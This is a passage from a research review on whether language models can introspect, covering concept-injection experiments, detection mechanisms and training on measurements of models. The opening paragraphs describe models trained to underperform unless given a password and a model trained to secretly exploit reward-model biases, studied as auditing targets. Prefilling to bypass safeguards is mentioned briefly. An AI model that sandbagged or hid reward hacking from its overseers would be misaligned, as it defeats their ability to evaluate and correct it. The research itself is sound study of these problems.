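Many false reports imitate descriptions of other models in the adapter's training data, much as a model trained on human explanations can imitate those. The two underperforming models often claimed to answer some category of question wrongly unless the prompt contained a password, which was true of models in the training set but not of them. The choice of training examples also affected what the adapter reported. In one comparison, adding a set of benign models to the training data cut correct reports of harmful behaviour from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had learned to predict harmless answers.

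Singh and colleagues worry more generally that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for one task instead of developing a general capacity for introspection. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' results count against this. On a smaller model, a single fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and the smallest one-layer adapter achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. A fixed vector can't contain a separate description for each model, so the fine-tuned networks must already have held the information in a form that was easy to put into words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out an ability the model already has, but they don't claim that the model introspects in Binder and colleagues' sense.

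They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model while hiding that aim. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 known habits with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned trying to get a higher score, which was the reason for all the habits. The adapter had been trained to report only one behaviour per model, so it had not been trained to identify a single goal behind many behaviours.

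## Whether a model notices a concept planted in its activations

A model that describes habits it acquired in fine-tuning may draw on something stored in its weights. Reporting what its current activations represent is a different ability, and it is hard to test because experimenters don't usually know what the activations mean. In 2025, Lindsey avoided this problem by adding the pattern for a known concept to the activations of nine of Anthropic's Claude models and asking each model whether it noticed anything.

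### Planting the concept

To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply. From these he subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

The result, v, is a concept vector. It represents what distinguishes bread from other topics, though it may also carry meanings that nobody intended. To inject it, the experimenter replaces the activations h at that layer with

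h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. Later layers then work from the altered activations, but the visible text stays the same.

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply. In one example, he made the injected vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it wrote that it detected nothing.

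### Why the order of the reply matters

On its own, naming the concept is weak evidence that the model noticed it, because the injection itself makes the word more probable, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Answering "yes" is better evidence, because a pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". To get from that pattern to "yes", the network has to compute something about its own activations, such as whether they fit the conversation.

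Timing also matters, because once the model has written about bread, it could infer the injection from its own text. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. In one reply that failed this test, the model first denied an injection, then described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

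### How often Claude succeeded

Lindsey tried 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model reports 20% of injections, never gives a false alarm, and receives an injection on half the trials. After a "no", the probability that there was an injection falls only from 50% to 44%.

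The injection also had to be of moderate strength. Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, and under strong ones the concept dominated the reply. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and with "vegetables" it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections often produced garbled text. Sometimes the concept affected the wording of a denial, as when the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

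One possible shortcut is that the model says "yes" because this gives it a chance to talk about bread. Lindsey tested this by telling the model that, if it detected nothing, it should talk about any concept it liked. The model could then mention bread without reporting an injection, but it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

Explaining the setup to the model mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to recognise the concept in only 2 of 50 replies.

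### A word the model did not choose

Users can write part of a Claude model's reply by prefilling it. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models typically said it was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended.

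Injecting the matching concept before the prefilled word reduced denials more than injecting an unrelated one did. Injecting the matching concept after the word had no similar effect. The text was the same each time, so the model's answer depended on activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey thinks the model compares the word with what it had been about to say.

A weaker possible reading is that the injection made the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" looked like a reasonable answer when the model later considered the question afresh. Lindsey accepts that the model could be using anything from its first processing of the sentence to a finished intention. Injection worked best at a layer only slightly past the middle of the network, which suggests that this ability works differently from the detection of injected thoughts.

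### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others, and injected each one at many layers and strengths. Counting only coherent replies, they found:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
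|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, worst to best layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept, worst to best layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The false-alarm figures come from few trials. With none in 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

Both models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something has changed without access to what the change was. On their account, a correct name comes later, because the injection keeps pushing the reply towards the concept.

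They base this partly on the wrong guesses. "Apple" seems to be a default answer for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama has no such default, so its preference for "apple" under injection remains unexplained. Even excluding "apple", both models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". However, the model that graded the replies was told to accept related words as correct, so near misses would not have appeared among the wrong guesses, and their absence is only weak evidence against partial access. Accepting related words also makes the naming rates in the table higher than they would be if only exact matches counted.

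The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Its correct guesses appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. This would make sense if the model defaulted early to "apple" unless the injection had time to steer it towards the right word.

In another test, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the substituted word caused no false alarms. They also tried stopping the injection before the reply began. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been at layers 50 to 90. The difference was not significant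 at layers 20 to 40, so only the later layers provide evidence that naming depends on continued injection.

Together, these tests are good evidence that these two models can detect a planted concept without naming it correctly. It is harder to establish whether Claude can too, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter its activations, but some of Lindsey's own results suggest that it can. Vectors in random directions, at a much greater strength, led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it claimed to notice had no clear pattern.

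Models may also detect injections more often than their replies indicate. In trials where the two open models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald estimated the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection, but later layers reversed this increase.

### Whether the injection simply makes "yes" more likely

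A model might say "yes" because the injection makes it agree with anything. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because this effect would appear only when a concept is injected. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting the Disturbance* on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They injected a concept and asked the model whether it had detected a thought. In other trials with an injection, they asked a question whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

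The model's preference for "YES" is its score for that word minus its score for "NO". Without an injection, this difference was −3.96 for the detection question, which asks about the model's own state. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the difference by 3.19 for that question and by 3.22 for the factual questions, such as the one about breathing underwater. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the increases for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The model was no more sensitive to injections when asked about its own state than when asked about facts.

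At that strongest setting, Hahami and colleagues' usual measure, which counted any shift towards "YES" as a detection, gave an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3%. But −3.96 plus 3.19 is still below zero, so on average the model would have answered "NO".

The result doesn't directly extend to larger models. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias on 20 such questions, although Qwen's answers included a claim of special interest in fruit in 22.7% of trials.

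But the bias was larger when the false questions resembled the detection question more closely. The researchers told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands, and would do so on half the trials. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16.3% of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injected thoughts at the same setting, so the bias does not account for all the detections, but it probably accounts for some.

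They also asked each model whether another model, shown only in a transcript, had received an injection. At many layers, the model said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. It had no evidence about whether the other model had received an injection, so its reports about itself at those layers are not good evidence of introspection. At some early layers, though, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in the other model, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states.

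Lederman and Mahowald later lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about the other model had a much longer prompt than the question about Qwen itself. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate at the early layers dropped too. When they shortened the prompt about another model, Qwen answered "yes" more often than with the long one, though often still less than when asked about itself. The remaining gap favours direct access, but they consider the results too sensitive to wording to rely on.

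### An injected thought or anything unusual

Even if the "yes" depends on the model's state, it could mean "something is odd here" rather than "someone has altered my activations". In Lindsey's design, both are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them with a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslighting". In these trials, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

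Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection". They raised few false alarms on ordinary trials and detected a fair number of injections, but they also often classified the gaslighting trials as injections. The researchers then added a third option, for manipulation through the text. With three options, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen3 mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and also failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

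With two options, calling the gaslighting an injection is an understandable mistake, because the instruction probably does change the activations and the model has no better answer available. The failure with three options is more informative, because the instruction about the obsession is right there in the prompt. Models that can't use even this evidence are unlikely to be carefully tracing where a thought came from.

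Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack introspection, because a system could represent its own states without knowing what caused them. Their example of a threshold rule shows that a model could also recognise injections without representing anything as its own state. Their result limits what we can infer from a "yes" in these open models, and fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection gives little information about content.

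### Finding the altered sentence

A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between numbered sentences, so Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one, and asked which it was. When they injected the concept at the third layer, the model was right 88% of the time (chance was 10%). When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance was 50%). So this small model had usable information about the change, even though it failed the yes-or-no test.

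Both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers. Hahami and colleagues found that attention shifted towards the altered sentence immediately after an early injection, and that later layers gradually turned this shift into an answer. A late injection leaves too few layers for that. They think the model uses the same general mechanisms as for ordinary text, not a special circuit for introspection.

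The altered sentence may simply attract the model's attention, making its number a more likely answer to any question. Asking the model which sentence was the saddest, with the same injections, would help test this.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how difficult the task is in the first place. If an injection leaves an obvious trace, finding it may say little about a model's ability to examine the rest of its computation. They used OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from throughout its training, and a list of nine sentences. On the same trials, they compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained to find the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. The injections were four times the size of typical activations:

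| Version of the model | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights, so the architecture alone spreads some trace of the injection to later tokens. In a separate experiment with no question about the injection, the trace was still readable in random networks 256 tokens after the list. During pretraining, the model learns to turn such information into an answer. The released base model can do this without post-training, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes yes-or-no detection to a circuit that base models lack.

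The comparison between the probe and the model is uneven because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials at a time, while the model received no examples. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the same trace. The results depended heavily on the setting, which the researchers chose after trying many others. With the injection at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released base model was right only 37.7% of the time. Rubin and colleagues therefore don't rule out introspection, but they show that success at this task requires much less than a general ability to inspect one's own computation.

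### What a planted concept can show about ordinary reasoning

The main advantage of injecting a concept is that the text doesn't reveal it. This is hard to achieve in experiments on undisturbed activations. In the label-prediction task that Singh and colleagues re-examined, the model read descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and the labels computed from its activations largely followed the ethical content of the text. When the researchers instead used labels based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the most common label.

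In another experiment, the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France was Rome rather than Paris. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured each answer. A simple classifier that was given only two of the names, and nothing about the conflict, generally did at least as well. On one measure, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time.

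Lindsey also produced a known state without an injection by telling models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. Their activations matched the "aquariums" vector more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though the match was above the baseline in both cases. This shows some control over internal states, but the setup would not make a good test of self-report because the prompt names the word.

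Injecting a concept changes a model's activations without changing the text it reads, so injection provides some of the best evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state and not just on the text. This counts against the view that models can only imitate human self-descriptions. But models never encounter injections in training or normal use. A model that fails to detect one might still have access to states it produces itself, and a model that succeeds may be relying on how unusual the altered state is.

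A model that detects planted concepts by noticing something unusual in its activations would find nothing unusual in its ordinary reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used its normal method of adding, which involves two pathways. A model that reliably noticed every planted concept could therefore still say, wrongly, that it carried the 1. Explaining reasoning also requires describing how several steps led to an answer, while a concept vector represents a topic, such as bread.

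The prefilling experiment is closer to normal use. Users sometimes write part of a model's response to get around its safeguards, so it is useful for a model to be able to check whether it chose its own words. But even when the injection led Opus 4.1 to accept "bread" as its own choice, the model made up a reason for having thought of it.

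## What post-training adds to the detection of planted concepts

The models that most reliably denied an injection when there was none had all gone through post-training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tested whether post-training matters by comparing three versions of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model: the base model, the chat model Google made from it, and a copy of the chat model in which the researchers had disabled the tendency to refuse requests. They planted concepts using Lindsey's method and asked each version whether it detected an injected thought.

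| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injection strength | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model | 4 | about 39% | 0% |
| Chat model, refusals disabled | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

At strength 4, the base model and the chat model reported injections about equally often. But in trials without an injection, the base model still answered "yes" 42.3% of the time, while the chat model never did.

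### Why equal rates show no detection

Suppose each version goes through 1,000 trials, half of them with an injection. Rounding both of the base model's rates to 42%, we would get:

| Version | "Yes" in 500 trials with an injection | "Yes" in 500 trials without | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 210 | 210 | 50% | 50% |
| Chat model, strength 4 | 195 | 0 | 100% | 38% |
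| Refusals disabled, strength 2 | 319 | 37 | 90% | 28% |

The chance of an injection is 50% both before and after the base model answers, so its 210 correct reports are coincidences. A model that only imitates text would behave this way, because the prompt is the same whether or not there is an injection.

The base network may still contain a trace of the injection that its "yes" or "no" answer does not reflect. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, a base model could usually identify which of nine sentences the researchers had altered. It therefore seems that the base model already has some sensitivity to the change, and that post-training adds the judgement of whether a change occurred.

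### Comparing replies instead of copying them

To find out which stage of post-training matters, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage. The base model raised many false alarms, and so did the version fine-tuned on example replies. False alarms fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, DPO minimises

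−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where y₊ is the preferred reply, y₋ the rejected one, π the probability the model now gives a reply, and π₀ the probability it gave before this stage. The constant β sets the scale, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only makes the example reply more probable.

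The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version further in several ways, using 5,000 pairs, and subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO without the comparison to the earlier model | +12.8 points |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred replies only | −13.5 points |
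| DPO with preferred and rejected replies reversed | −21.8 points |

Training the model to compare preferred replies with rejected ones taught it to detect planted concepts, but training it only to imitate the preferred replies did not. The subject of the pairs mattered little. The model still learned to do this when the researchers left out any one subject area, and training on any single area produced at least some of the ability. So the model learned to report planted concepts without seeing examples of such reports.

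It is unclear why the comparison has this effect. Making rejected replies less probable might train a model to avoid unfounded claims, which would reduce false alarms, but that doesn't explain why the model still answers "yes" when a concept has been injected. The gain is also modest. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 7.0% of injected trials after DPO, compared with 4.6% after fine-tuning on the preferred replies.

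### A default "no"

To see how the chat version of Gemma reaches its answer, the researchers broke its computation down into features, as in the addition case. They propose that two groups of features are involved. Gate features, found in layers 45 to 61, favour "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Features called evidence carriers, concentrated just after the injection at layer 37, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. In simplified form,

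gate = max(0, g − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − …),

where g is the gate's activity without an injection, each e is the activity of one evidence carrier, and each w is the strength with which that carrier suppresses the gate. If g is 10 and a planted concept activates three carriers that subtract 2, 3 and 4, the gate falls to 1 and no longer prevents a "yes". Another concept may activate other carriers, but they suppress the same gates.

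When the researchers set the gates to the activity levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Removing the features that most strongly favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

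An injection therefore seems to work mainly by suppressing the answer "no" rather than by promoting the answer "yes". This counts against the suspicion that some concept vectors simply push the model towards agreement. The researchers also paired concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two. In 23.3% of pairs, both the difference and its reverse triggered detection, which should not happen if detection came from a push towards agreement.

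The most important gate responds much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds this mechanism. But the mechanism does not show whether the model represents the change as a change within itself. It adds up signs of disturbance until they outweigh a default answer, much like the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues described, which could give accurate reports without monitoring anything.

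The gates also matter less for naming the concept. When the researchers made the model begin its reply by claiming a detection, it named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates. Naming seems to rely largely on other parts of the network, in later layers.

### Why disabling refusals increases detection

A chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is an activation, the researchers disabled refusals by replacing h with

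h′ = h − (h · r)r,

which removes the part of h that lies along r. They suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit suppresses accurate reports as well as false ones. In support of this, detection also rose substantially when they fine-tuned chat models to prefer replies that affirm having such states. The trained denials that DeTure counted might therefore hide some true reports.

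Disabling refusals need not make the model better at telling injected trials from others. Suppose each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies in a bell curve, and that an injection raises the average by 1.8 standard deviations. The model says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, measured here from the average without an injection:

| Threshold | Detections | False alarms |
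|---|---|---|
| 3.04 standard deviations | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1.45 standard deviations | 64% | 7% |

These rates closely match those of the chat model before and after the researchers disabled refusals. A lower threshold applied to the same evidence would therefore be enough to explain the improvement. It could not explain the difference between the base and chat models, because changing the base model's threshold would raise or lower both of its rates together.

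### Gates and routers

In September 2026, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* described a similar division in three smaller chat models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Zou, Sun and colleagues used ten possible positions for the injection, and the model could also answer "none". They read the answer from the first output token, so the model could not draw on its own earlier words and no second model had to judge the reply.

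The models named the right position in 44–66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are favourable because they cover only the concepts that each model located best. When there was no injection, the models wrongly named a position in 11% (Qwen), 12% (Gemma) and 37% (Llama) of trials. Llama's false-alarm rate was 87% when the positions had shuffled digits as labels.

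Zou and colleagues looked for the mechanism in attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier positions to later ones. In each model they found 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that influence which position it reports. They tested this by copying the heads' outputs from one trial to another. When they copied the gate heads' outputs from a trial without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads carried a location. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the model reported the router's position 38–40% of the time and the gate's position 3–5% of the time.

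Both studies found that the mechanism that determines whether a model reports a change is partly separate from the one that supplies the details. They place the first mechanism in different parts of the model. Macar and colleagues' gates are features of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. They found that no single attention head did much to predict which concepts the model would detect, and that removing whole layers of attention had little effect. Zou and colleagues studied only attention heads and chose the 32 gate heads as a group.

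The difference in tasks may explain much of this. To say where a change occurred, the model has to use attention to carry information from that position to the place where it answers. The later mechanisms also supply different details, a position in one study and the name of a concept in the other. A fair comparison would test both kinds of gate in the same model on both tasks. It would also need to include a base model. Zou and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results don't show whether post-training created their gate heads.

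### Training models to detect injections

Macar and colleagues also trained the chat version of Gemma to detect injections, but changed it only by adding one fixed vector to its activations. They trained on 400 concepts and tested on 100 others, where detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. As with the fixed vector in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, the model must already have had the information. Macar and colleagues think their vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it detects.

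*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) retrained small Llama models more extensively, on the task from *Detecting the Disturbance* of finding the altered sentence among ten. Chance accuracy is 10%. Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the 1-billion-parameter model, from 14.4% to 34.7% in the 3-billion one and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8-billion one. The two larger models could already reach 100% at their best settings before this training, so it mainly helped them succeed at more settings. Every trial included an injection, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate.

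Hahami and colleagues also report that the ability carried over, without further training, to finding the stronger of two injections. The smallest model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, after it had learned to name the concept as well as the sentence. The untrained model had tended to choose the weaker injection, and training may mostly have corrected that tendency. At its best setting, the trained model chose correctly every time, so it learned something that transfers, but not reliably.

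Training can also produce high detection rates with few false alarms. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models and tested them on 121 concepts absent from the training data. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before fine-tuning and 95.5% after, and it then named the concept in 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% after fine-tuning. No model raised a false alarm on unaltered activations in the main test, but Gemma 2 9B did so 4–6% of the time in a side experiment that varied the injection's position in the text.

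Training taught Gemma to recognise only a certain family of vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested it with vectors computed by other methods and measured how closely their directions matched those of the training vectors, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The detection rate was 89–96% for vectors with cosines of about 0.8 or more, but at most 9% for equally large vectors with cosines below 0.3. The training encouraged this narrowness, because one example in eight contained a random vector that the model had to learn not to report as a concept.

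The training also made the models worse in other ways. Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The trained Qwen complied with 23% of harmful requests even without an injection, compared with 1% before training. Detecting an injection did not help models resist it. When the researchers used injections to push models towards wrong answers, the trained models gave those answers more often than the originals did.

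### The words a model has available

All this training concerns states that experimenters create. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's ordinary internal states it can report. They studied several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

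J = average of ∂h(final layer, later position) / ∂h(this layer, this position).

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to produce at some point, even if not now. The J-space consists of combinations of a small number of these word patterns. About 25 patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

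When the model had silently chosen a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before it answered. Swapping that pattern for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This result is partly true by construction, since the lens is designed to find patterns that affect the model's words. So the researchers also took concept vectors computed by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a part outside it. With the two parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part. In a version of the injected-thought test, the part outside the J-space produced few reports, even at much greater strength.

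The same patterns also affect reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as predicted 70% of the time.

Other processing doesn't depend on the J-space. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked it how long the lines were, numbers appeared there, and it answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

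According to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study for general readers, the J-space already exists in the base model, and post-training adds the assistant's point of view. When a user mentions taking a dose of medicine without realising it is dangerous, the word "WARNING" appears in the post-trained model's J-space while the model is still reading the message. In the base model, it appears only once the reply starts. Like the work on injections, this suggests that post-training changes how a model uses representations that are largely there already.

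### Whether this explains what a model can report

A natural hypothesis is that a model can report reasoning that passes through the J-space and has to guess about the rest. The evidence is good for single words, but the hypothesis is still conjecture for explanations of reasoning, because Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model could report a concept or a number, not whether it could accurately explain how it had solved a problem.

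The hypothesis might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. Perhaps its two pathways ran outside the J-space, as the processing behind line breaks does, so the model gave the explanation people usually give. But Gurnee and colleagues studied later models, and their evidence on small numbers is ambiguous. Swapping one number word's pattern for another's often failed to change a model's answers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or inside it in a form that the lens doesn't detect. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss "a sum near 92".

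Information outside the J-space can enter it when a question requires it, as happens with line lengths. A model might therefore be able to report more than its J-space contains at any given moment. But the question may instead lead the model to work out the length again, and its answer would then be correct without describing the process that placed the line breaks.

Even reasoning that passes through the J-space may be only partly reportable. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A model that reported these numbers would describe its intermediate results correctly, but it could still be wrong about how it added 4 and 17.

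## Training on measurements of the model instead of human labels

Nobody could have written a true account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 before Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation. Developers could turn findings like this into training examples. They would run an experiment on a model, write the result as a sentence, and train the model to produce that sentence when asked. If q is a question about a model M, and T(M, q) is the answer that the experiment gives, training minimises the average of

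−log p(T(M, q) | q).

The loss is the same kind used in ordinary training on text, and the model still learns by imitation, but the target now depends on what the model does. When the usual human explanation differs from the measured one, training makes the human explanation less probable.

Binder and colleagues trained models on measurements from recorded replies, and Plunkett and colleagues used decision weights they had trained into the model. This kind of training is harder for computations that nobody designed.

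### From an experiment to a training sentence

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned "explainer" models to answer questions about a "target" model. They took the answers from three sorts of experiment:

- **What a feature represents.** A feature here is a direction in the target's activations. Another language model had looked at texts in which the feature was active and written a short description, such as "city names".
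- **What changes when activations are swapped.** The researchers replaced some of the target's activations with those from a different prompt and recorded its new answer.
- **Which parts of the input mattered.** They removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and recorded whether the target's answer changed, and to what.

To turn an activation swap into a training example, the researchers first give the target the prompt "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers that includes France and Italy, and it answers "France". They then give it the same prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris" and save its activations at one token, averaged over a block of layers. Finally, they rerun the Paris prompt, replacing the original activations at that token and in those layers with the saved ones.

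Suppose the answer is now "Italy". The training question is how the output would change, and it contains the Paris prompt, the saved activations and the place where the researchers inserted them. The training answer is that the most likely output would change to "Italy". If the target had still answered "France", the training answer would be that the output would remain unchanged. The result of the experiment determines what goes into the sentence template, which people wrote.

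The explainer receives the saved activations as part of its input, in a position that normally holds a word's vector. Unlike Lindsey's models, it therefore doesn't have to detect a state that arises in its own processing.

### Explaining itself and explaining another model

To find out whether models explain themselves better than others do, Li and colleagues trained different explainers on the same measurements. For feature descriptions, a language model scored how closely each one matched the reference description, up to 100. For the other two tasks, the score is the percentage of answers that were exactly right:

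| Task | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Activation swaps | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Activation swaps | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Removed hints | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Removed hints | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Training made a large difference. Without it, the models got only 3–5% of the activation swaps right. In every row, the target explained itself better than the other model explained it.

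Models closely related to the target also have some of this advantage. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, scored 77.0 on Llama 3.1 8B's features, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping from the small model's activations to the large one's. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from having compatible activations, which close relatives also have. Song and colleagues had warned that similarity between models can look like self-knowledge.

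Compatible activations also reduce the amount of training data needed, which matters because good feature descriptions are expensive to produce. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, Llama reached 71% of its final score on feature descriptions, or about 54, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. A simple lookup that copied the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, but it searched the full training set.

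The activation swaps are weaker evidence that the explainer learned to read activations. Explainers trained without the saved activations still scored 59.9 for Qwen, down from 64.0, and 45.2 for Llama, down from 48.6. The explainer can score well by learning where a swap usually changes the answer. For example, a swap at the last token of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers changed Llama's answer in 94% of test questions.

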